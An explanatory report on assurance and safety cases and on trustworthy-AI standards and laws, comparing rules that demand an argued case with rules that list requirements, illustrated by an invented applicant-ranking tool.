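# Assurance cases and trustworthy AI standards: what the rules ask for, and how formal the argument should be

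## What an assurance case is, and what standards and laws do

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property may be safety, security, reliability, fairness or anything else people need good reason to believe before they rely on the system. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Regulators in fields such as transport and medical devices ask for one before they approve a product. A company can use the same method to argue that an AI system is trustworthy. It will also face a growing number of standards and laws, many of which list requirements without asking for an argument.

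*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into three elements: a claim about a property of the system; evidence, meaning facts about the system's design, construction and testing; and an argument that this evidence is enough to establish the claim. A folder of test reports contains only evidence, so its readers have to work out for themselves what the reports prove.

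In an invented example, a tool ranks job applicants for employers, and its provider (the company that developed it and markets it under its own name) claims that the tool does not disadvantage women. In a test, the tool shortlisted 215 of 1,000 women (21.5%) and 250 of 1,000 men (25%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.86, which is above the provider's own minimum of 0.80.

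The test record is the evidence here, but it is not enough to support the claim by itself. The provider also has to argue that the selection-rate ratio is a sensible measure of disadvantage, that 0.80 is a defensible minimum, and that the applicants in the test resemble those the tool will rank once employers use it. The provider has good reason to write these points down, because they are not in the test record and a person who doubts the claim will probably start with one of them.

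### Who reads a case

People other than the official who approves a system also read its assurance case. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) lists engineers who create or refine the design, certifiers and safety assessors, operators who change their procedures, safety engineers who monitor the system in the field, and developers who modify it years later. An operator needs to know how the designers assumed people would use the system, because a change of procedure can make that assumption false. An assessor needs the working definition of "adequately safe" and a clear statement of which claims the developers think the evidence supports.

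Graydon's list also includes stakeholders who judge how safe a system is or will be. This category can include the people the system affects, though Graydon does not name them separately. For the ranking tool, these people are the applicants. They did not choose the tool, usually have no engineering training, and are harmed if the claim is false.

The reader with formal power over the system is the approval authority. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the subject, this is often the buyer in a private sale and may be a government body or its agent in a regulated field. One document may not serve every reader, so a provider can write more than one case for the same system, such as one for its developers and another for the regulator.

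### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies

The international standard for assurance cases is *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which engineers know as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and IEEE, a professional association of engineers, issue it jointly. It fixes the structure of a case and the names of its parts so that readers can compare cases from different companies.

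Under this standard, a case is a record with three fields. The main field holds the top-level claim and the whole argument for it. The evidence field holds the evidence items. The report field holds a narrative introduction, whose stated goal must correspond to the top-level claim.

Most of the logic lies in the main field, which has a recursive definition. A "supported claim" is a claim, an argument for it and, where needed, a list of contexts: definitions of terms, assumptions common to the field, or references to documents about the system. The argument takes one of three forms:

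- an inference, meaning a reasoning step that derives the claim from other supported claims, each with an argument of its own;
- a reference to an item of evidence that supports the claim directly;
- a placeholder, which the standard calls an undeveloped argument.

A case that contains a placeholder is incomplete. A reader who follows the inferences down from the top therefore ends at evidence or at a gap that the writer has marked. The provider's case, set out in this way, might run as follows:

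- Top-level claim: the tool does not disadvantage women.
  - Context: "disadvantage" means a selection-rate ratio below 0.80.
  - Inference from two further claims:
    - In the test the ratio was at least 0.80. Evidence: the test record, which gives 0.86.
    - Applicants in the test resemble those whom the tool will rank in use. Undeveloped argument, until the provider has evidence for it.

This outline depends heavily on the definition of "disadvantage", but places it in a context, where the provider can state it without arguing for it. The standard requires some mechanism to ensure that each term has one unambiguous meaning, but doesn't require that the meaning be a good one.

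Each item of evidence has four fields: the artefact itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions behind it. Uncertainty covers the credibility of the source as well as the accuracy of the measurement. For the test record, the provider would have to state which version of the tool it tested and on whom, who ran the test, and what it assumed about the applicants.

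Claims must also be exact. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, the companion vocabulary, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the limits within which an unambiguously defined property falls, and about the limits on the uncertainty about it, for a given period and under stated conditions. "The tool is fair" does not meet this definition. It would come much closer if rewritten as "The selection-rate ratio will stay at or above 0.80 for applicants to office jobs during the coming year", but it would still lack a limit on uncertainty.

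ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 lets the writer choose any top-level claim and any way of presenting the case, from prose to diagrams. An annex compares its terms with those of GSN and CAE, two diagram notations for arguments, and SACM, a data model for storing and exchanging arguments. According to its introduction, the standard "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents", so a correctly structured case can still rest on a poor test. Work on the case should begin at the earliest stage of the system's life and continue to the last, because a change in the system's design, surroundings or use can undo an assumption behind the argument. If the provider retrains the ranking tool, or an employer starts to use it for a different kind of job, the old test may no longer support the claim.

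### Standards, certificates and laws

A standard of this sort is not binding unless a contract or a law obliges a company to follow it. *Standard vs certificate*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a standard as a document of agreed requirements, specifications or guidelines, and explains that in many cases a company can simply declare that it meets them.

A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one must go to an outside certification body. Unlike a standard or a certificate, a law applies whether or not the company has chosen it, and a public authority can enforce it.

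A certificate's value depends on what its standard covers. A product standard sets requirements for what a company sells, while a management-system standard sets requirements for the company's policies, its objectives and the processes by which it pursues them. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 9001, on quality management. Auditors from the organisation itself, a customer or regulator, or an independent firm may check conformity with such a standard, but only an independent firm's audit can lead to certification. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021) states that the resulting certificate covers the management system, not the organisation or its products and services.

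If the provider of the ranking tool holds a certificate of this kind, an employer can conclude that the provider has procedures for specifying what its product should do, monitoring the result and dealing with faults. The employer cannot conclude that the ratio is 0.86, or that it is above 0.80. A product standard for ranking tools could set a minimum ratio, and a certificate against it would then be about the tool. That certificate would show that the tool met the minimum, but it would not include the standards committee's reasons for choosing that minimum.

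In the European Union, a voluntary standard can acquire legal effect. Harmonised standards are developed by a recognised European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) at the European Commission's request to support EU legislation. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since it is up to public authorities to disprove conformity. Companies can still show compliance in other ways.

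The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text of the law reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warns that a standard may not cover every necessary aspect even if it is referenced in the Official Journal.

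This limit applies to EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems, the category on which the AI Act places its main product requirements. The Commission announced in October 2026 that it had published the reference to the standard (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption about its quality management, but not about the share of women on a shortlist.

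### Three senses of "formal"

People who want assurance cases to be more formal do not all want the same thing. Graydon distinguishes three properties that people call "formality".

Formality can mean a fixed syntax, with rules about which elements an argument may contain and how they may connect. GSN, for example, lets one claim support another but restricts where evidence may attach. The words inside each box can be ordinary English, so a claim like "the tool is nice" follows the syntax. The record structure of 15026-2 is also formal in this sense.

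The word can also refer to using symbols instead of natural language. An engineer might write that an aircraft's thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground. Graydon writes this in symbols as ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, which means that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the thrust reversers are not enabled. The writer first has to define each symbol in words, and a computer that manipulates the formula has no access to those definitions.

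In its third sense, formality means using deduction instead of induction. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, the ratio in the test was 0.86 and the minimum is 0.80, so the ratio in the test was above the minimum. The step from the test to next year's applicants is inductive, because the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could still overturn it.

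These properties can occur separately. The provider's deduction about the ratio is in plain English and needs no diagram. A GSN diagram has a fixed syntax, but it usually contains natural language and inductive steps.

An inductive argument can always be made to look deductive. Graydon gives an example from safety engineering, where engineers typically argue that all hazards are under control because the team searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every one it found. An accident caused by a hazard nobody had found would refute that conclusion. If the engineers change the first premise to "the team found all the hazards", the conclusion follows with certainty, but the doubt moves to the premise. The provider could do the same by adding the premise that future applicants will be just like those in the test.

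This creates a difficulty for the official definition. The first two of the four parts of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series, the vocabulary and 15026-2, both say that an assurance case gives a "convincing and sound argument", and their notes define a sound argument as one whose premises are all true and guarantee its conclusion. Few real cases would meet a literal reading of this definition, since Graydon finds inductive logic in most safety arguments and Rushby expects argument steps to justify their claims strongly without proving them. The standard leaves some room, because it treats uncertainty about an inference as normal and lets writers include uncertainty in the claim itself. For example, a writer can claim that the ratio will probably stay above 0.80, which is easier to defend than claiming that it will.

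### Two disputes

The first disagreement is over whether conforming to a standard is enough, or whether a provider should also have to argue its case. Rushby says standards essentially specify what evidence to produce, but not why that evidence is enough. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and gives no explicit rationale for its methods. Its record is still excellent. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for it. He suggests that a sound argument must have informed the committee's work, though the committee never published it. But the record comes from past systems and methods, and it is unclear how relevant it is when either is new. The Commission values harmonised standards for their legal certainty, because a provider can know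 in advance what it has to do. An open-ended duty to convince a regulator offers less certainty.

The second disagreement is over how formal an assurance case's argument should be. Some engineers favour a shared diagram notation. Others want as much of the argument as possible in symbolic logic that a machine can check. Rushby complains that the existing notations lack a rigorous semantics, and puts precise interpretation ahead of graphical convenience. A third group prefers plain language that the people affected have helped to shape. Graydon worries that formalisation may limit the audience to people who can read formal logic, and in 2015 considered it an open question whether the benefits outweighed such drawbacks. The answer depends on which errors formality catches and who can still understand the argument.

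## Rules that ask for an argued case

Some rules require developers to argue that their system is acceptable, support the argument with evidence and submit it for someone else to judge. Lawmakers and standards committees have good reason to write such rules, because lists of requirements lag behind new technology and the developer usually knows more about a system than anyone who has to approve it.

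### Why make the developer argue

Rushby attributes the lag to how requirements are developed. In the earliest form of assurance, investigators studied accidents and published practices to prevent a repeat. Building codes show that this can work well. But the method doesn't anticipate new kinds of failure, which become the main worry as systems grow more complex and less like their predecessors. Newer guidelines tend to state what developers must achieve rather than how, but they still draw on experience with older systems.

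Suppose the provider of the ranking tool releases a version that also writes a short summary of each applicant. A rule for ranking tools might require a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80, and the new version might still reach 0.86. But the summaries could emphasize career breaks, which are more common among women, and employers who read them could then turn down more women at interview. The provider would still have met every listed requirement. If it instead had to show that the tool does not disadvantage women, its case would be incomplete until it addressed the summaries.

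Automated driving raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes its examples from an earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping. Some of the regulation's requirements have a metric and a reference value, so the car passes or fails each test and the manufacturer can submit a table of results. Others are general, such as the requirement to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" collisions. The manufacturer must first work out which traffic situations fall into that category, and then use figures to argue that the car copes with them.

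The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the design records, the failed tests and the engineers who can explain them. A regulator that has to prove a system dangerous must first obtain this evidence, and the system may be on sale in the meantime. When the developer has to prove the system acceptable, missing evidence counts against the developer, who is best able to supply it. Harmonised standards put the burden of proof back on the authorities, who have to show that a product following one does not meet the legal requirements.

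After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore oil operators responsible for showing that their installations were safe. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory.

This second reason is weaker when several companies build a system together. In October 2026 the UK discussed whether a supplier could get approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UK's paper listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. The provider of the ranking tool would face similar difficulties if it had built the tool on another company's language model and knew little about the training data.

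### What the engineering rules demand

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that engineers write assurance cases in aerospace, railways, road vehicles and healthcare, and that regulators in several fields promote them. The table shows who judges the case under the main rules and what happens if they are not convinced.

| Rule | Field | Who judges the case | Effect of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-056 | UK military systems | Ministry of Defence officials, with independent advice | The responsible official withholds authorisation |
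| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | An independent assessor, then the safety authority | The system gets no safety approval |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | An assessor independent of the developers | The manufacturer corrects the problems and repeats the assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Reviewers in the manufacturer's safety process | More work before release, but no legal penalty of its own |
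| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer | The developer cannot claim conformity |
| FDA guidance | Infusion pumps | Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration | The pump gets no clearance for sale |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving | A national approval authority | The vehicle gets no approval under the regulation |

The first six let the developer choose the notation, so the argument can be in GSN, CAE or ordinary prose.

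The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Defence Standard 00-056, binds a company through its contract. Its definition of a safety case, which the Ministry quotes in its own procedures, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a particular use and setting. The case must show that the project is meeting its safety requirements and that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, "as low as reasonably practicable" means that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A separate safety case report summarises the arguments and evidence for decision-makers.

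Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), a procedure the ministry has since replaced, stakeholders and specialists reviewed a safety case report against their own knowledge. An independent safety auditor checked that the authors had followed the process, and an official with delegated authority authorised the report.

The open-ended duty created a demand for more detailed instructions. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the 2007 issue of the standard as "goal-based" and introduces a separate "standard of best practice" to help software developers comply with it. A rule that asks for an argument may therefore end up with its own lists of instructions, though contractors can depart from guidance more easily than from requirements.

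EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic railway signalling, is more specific about contents. Its safety case has six parts: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The technical safety report contains most of the engineering argument. It explains why the system works correctly, what happens when components fail, how outside influences such as electrical interference are handled, and under what conditions the system is safe to use.

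The part on related cases covers systems built from other systems. A company may write one case for a signalling computer, another for using that computer in a type of junction, and another for a particular station. The station's case can rely on the other two, but it has to show that the station meets the conditions of use stated in them.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Its safety case argues that the manufacturer has dealt with these hazards, and takes its evidence from "work products", the documents the standard requires at each stage of development. In September 2019, a working group of MISRA, a motor-industry body, published guidelines on writing this argument, according to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). Some manufacturers had simply collected the work products and treated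 them as the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers this inadequate for automated driving, where the manufacturer has to explain how the evidence contributes to safety.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, its image-recognition software may fail to recognise an overturned lorry because the training data contained none. The specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses such weaknesses in AI components. It calls for an assurance argument that the AI system meets its assigned safety requirements. The evidence has to cover the training and test data as well as the test results.

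UL 4600, which the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision, including self-driving cars. Under the standard, the developer writes a safety case arguing that the product is safe. There is no numerical limit on risk and no prescribed road test. The standard includes long lists of topics that the case should address, from sensor failures to the behaviour of pedestrians. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer can omit others if it explains why. The lists are a way to check that the argument is complete.

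The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began recommending safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body, after a run of failures. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Its guidance, drafted in 2010 and finalized in 2014, recommends that manufacturers include a safety case when they apply to sell a new or changed pump. The case should cover hazards such as software faults, electrical faults and user mistakes. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the same reviewers another way.

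### The UN rules on automated driving

An automated driving system does all of the driving while it is switched on. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted international rules for these systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States.

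The vote in June did not make either text binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The other text has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it finds that it cannot.

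The safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft also requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the same draft, lists what the manufacturer must supply, including a description of the conditions for which it designed the system (roads, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic), an account of how it found and reduced hazards, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Some of the performance requirements are strictly worded, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but none has a numerical threshold.

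According to published summaries, which mention no notation, the rules call for claims, arguments and evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed addition to the accompanying guidance that would clarify that the guidance's examples are not compulsory. Each manufacturer would have to fit its case to its own system, and the authority would judge that case on its merits.

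In countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the members of the EU, a government authority reads the case. It can question whether a simulation is realistic, audit the manufacturer or demand further tests. Members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's decision can allow a vehicle to be sold in many countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UK answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority misses flaws in the argument, the car could still end up on the roads of other countries.

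A safety case fits less easily into the US system, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

The UN rules do not yet settle how authorities should judge every part of a case. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed to requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and to assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore write a claim for each requirement and still not know what evidence the authority will accept for some of them.

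### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C, the aircraft software guideline, does not require an assurance case, although papers on assurance sometimes list it among standards that do. The developer must produce plans, reviews, test results and other records that meet the guideline's objectives, but does not have to explain why meeting them makes the software acceptable. The developer has to argue a case only to justify an alternative method, and the guideline mentions an assurance case as one way to do so. Rushby points out that this is awkward because the guideline does not state its own rationale.

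Michael Holloway of NASA has tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the guideline, and Rushby does so in detail for the section on reviewing high-level software requirements. That section appears intended to show that the software requirements correctly represent what the whole system needs from its software. Some objectives support this directly by requiring that everything the system needs appear correctly in the software requirements and that nothing appear there without a need.

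Five other objectives have a less obvious purpose. One is that the requirements be verifiable, but verifiable requirements can still be wrong. According to Rushby, verifiable requirements are easier to check, so a reviewer can have more confidence in the finding that they are correct. A developer who works from the guideline alone has to guess this purpose, so they cannot easily tell what a new method must achieve to replace an old one.

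### Developers of the most capable AI models

None of these engineering standards was written for companies that train general-purpose AI models. For those companies, the closest thing to a safety case duty is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. These providers can choose to sign the code's safety and security chapter as a way to show that they comply.

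A signatory sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company has allowed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification, how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision.

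These contents resemble those of an assurance case, with a top-level claim, reasons for it and the assumptions it depends on. The code does not prescribe a notation. It lets each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a reader has to judge both the criteria and the argument that the model meets them. The AI Office does not license models before release, but the Act lets the Commission demand more information, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines.

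California's SB 53, a September 2025 law covering developers of the largest models, requires disclosure instead. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass deaths. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer violates its own framework. But the law does not require the developer to convince anyone that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

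The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, cannot require anyone to produce a safety case, but its work shows developers what they might write. In 2024 it began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, focusing on models that might act autonomously or escape human control. Its researchers and their collaborators have also published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats arguments about a model's capabilities as one of several types, alongside arguments from conformity to norms.

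### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

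Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, severely criticized the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case had become a paperwork and box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ had failed to read the company's reports or otherwise check its work. The case also missed the danger that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach a very hot air duct, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely cause of the fire.

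Haddon-Cave argued that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He proposed that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house where possible.

This reply is fair but incomplete. The case did not create the danger, because the Nimrod's designers had put fuel and hot pipes close together decades before anyone wrote it. But the case falsely reassured the ministry, and the independent adviser failed to catch its flaws, although that was the adviser's job. A rule that requires an independent reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer reads the case critically.

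In its comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, welcomed the duty to write a safety case, but warned that under self-certification the case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It asked for independent assessment, either by the agency or by outside experts. It also insisted that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from existing standards, and that the agency would need objective criteria for comparing a system with a careful human driver.

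These proposals would combine the two kinds of rule. Listed requirements would set a minimum that anyone can check, and the case would cover whatever the list leaves out. The European Union's regulation on automated driving already takes this approach. It sets performance requirements and tests, and because the systems are so complex, it also requires the manufacturer to show through documentation that the systems pose no unreasonable risk.

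### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe, because they are then more likely to find the hazards.

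The provider of the ranking tool could choose flattering evidence without any dishonesty. Its staff might calculate several measures of disadvantage, find that women do badly on one of them, decide that this measure suits the product poorly, and build the case on the ratio of 0.86 instead. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. A standard that fixed the measure in advance would have prevented the choice, but it would also miss any harm that its measure does not detect and give developers less freedom to argue about new risks.

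Supporters of assurance cases accept that confirmation bias is a real danger, and Rushby treats countering it as one of the two main problems in evaluating a case. One remedy is to have a separate team attack the argument. Another is to require the case's writers to record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence, and to answer each one. Regulators can also run their own tests, as the UN rules allow. These remedies bring part of Leveson's method into the case. They depend on readers with the time, access and independence to look for faults, and the Nimrod's safety case had no such reader.

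### Whether requiring cases prevents accidents

There is little direct evidence that requiring safety cases reduces accidents. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. Such a survey can show what experienced people believe and why, but it cannot measure how a legal requirement affects accident rates.

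The effect of requiring safety cases is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and regulators seldom change one thing at a time. When Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms, it also moved responsibility for safety to a different regulator and brought in new rules on fire and explosion. Any improvement could have come from one of these changes, from better technology or from the shock of Piper Alpha. Aviation software makes the benefit harder to establish, since it achieved its excellent record under guidelines that don't require an explicit argument.

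The case for requiring an argument therefore rests mainly on reasoning about new technology and the burden of proof. That reasoning is strongest for systems without a long record, such as driverless cars and advanced AI models, and weaker for products similar to those a committee wrote its list for.

Automated driving may eventually supply better data. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report dangerous events, although Consumer Reports notes that crash counts mean little without the distance driven. Researchers can also use warning signs that occur more often than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a study that the European Commission presented in October 2026, researchers tested two such signs on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored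 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Such warning signs could show whether automated cars are becoming safer, but to credit the safety case for any improvement, researchers would still need to compare countries that require one with similar countries that do not.

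## Rules that ask for conformity to listed requirements

Most companies that sell AI systems never have to submit a safety case. Where rules apply to them, they usually have to meet a list of requirements and keep records showing that they did. The EU's AI Act works mainly this way, as do the international standards that companies follow to reassure their customers.

### The advantages of a list

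If a standard fixes the measure and the test, an employer choosing among ranking tools from five providers can compare five numbers, rather than follow five separate assurance cases that may each define disadvantage differently. An auditor can also make the same checks at every company. When the auditor and a company disagree, they can at least identify the clause in dispute, whereas two people who disagree about a free-form argument may not even agree on what it has to prove.

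A list is also cheaper for small firms. A provider with ten employees probably has nobody who can write a good assurance case, but it can buy a standard. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft European standard on risk management from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The committee that wrote the standard may also know of failures that a small firm has never seen. But the firm may also need to pay for other standards, staff time to apply them and, if its customers insist, a certificate.

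The legal certainty of harmonised standards also lets a developer plan its budget and release date around a known set of tasks. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* adds that such standards help turn regulation into usable engineering practice.

All these advantages depend on how specific the requirements are. The employer can compare five providers' selection-rate ratios only if the standard prescribes that ratio. If the standard requires only that each provider have a procedure for choosing a measure, the employer learns only that the five providers have procedures. Most of the AI standards that companies can follow today are closer to this second kind.

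### Who writes the standards

International AI standards come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which each have one vote and send experts to draft the texts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, writes its own AI guidance after consulting the public.

The European counterpart of SC 42 is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC established in June 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. The national bodies of 34 countries belong to CEN and CENELEC, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Experts who want to take part apply through a national body.

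JTC 21 can adopt an international standard unchanged, and the European Commission prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law. Where they do not, the committee writes a new text. A text becomes a harmonised standard in the following steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements to cover. It sent its first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
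2. JTC 21 drafts the standard. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the approved text.
5. The Commission reviews the text. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

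An annex to each harmonised standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements. After a reference to the standard is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to review standards. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they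 fitted together.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, and check whether its procedures are working. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from. The organisation must explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each control.

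Like any management-system certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the provider's procedures, not its products. It shows an employer that the provider of the ranking tool has a process for assessing effects on job applicants. That has some value, because a provider without such a process might not notice if the tool began to rank women lower after an update. But one certified provider could sell a tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.95, and another could sell one with a ratio of 0.60.

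The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. In ISO's management-system standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

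For the provider of the ranking tool, losing a large customer is a risk in ISO's sense but not in the Act's. The Act treats the wrongful rejection of women by the tool as a risk, even if the women never find out and the provider loses nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the provider to consider such effects in its impact assessment, but the Commission wanted a standard whose main purpose was compliance with the Act.

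### The NIST framework

NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework at the direction of Congress and published it in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The provider of the ranking tool would assign responsibility for risks, work out who could be affected and how, test for those effects, and decide which risks to reduce first. The framework also describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, transparency and fairness. NIST acknowledges that an organisation may have to trade one against another.

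NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. It also does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate, because it considers this a matter for the organisation, its sector and the law. A company that follows the framework has therefore organised its decisions about risk in a recognised way, but has not met a threshold.

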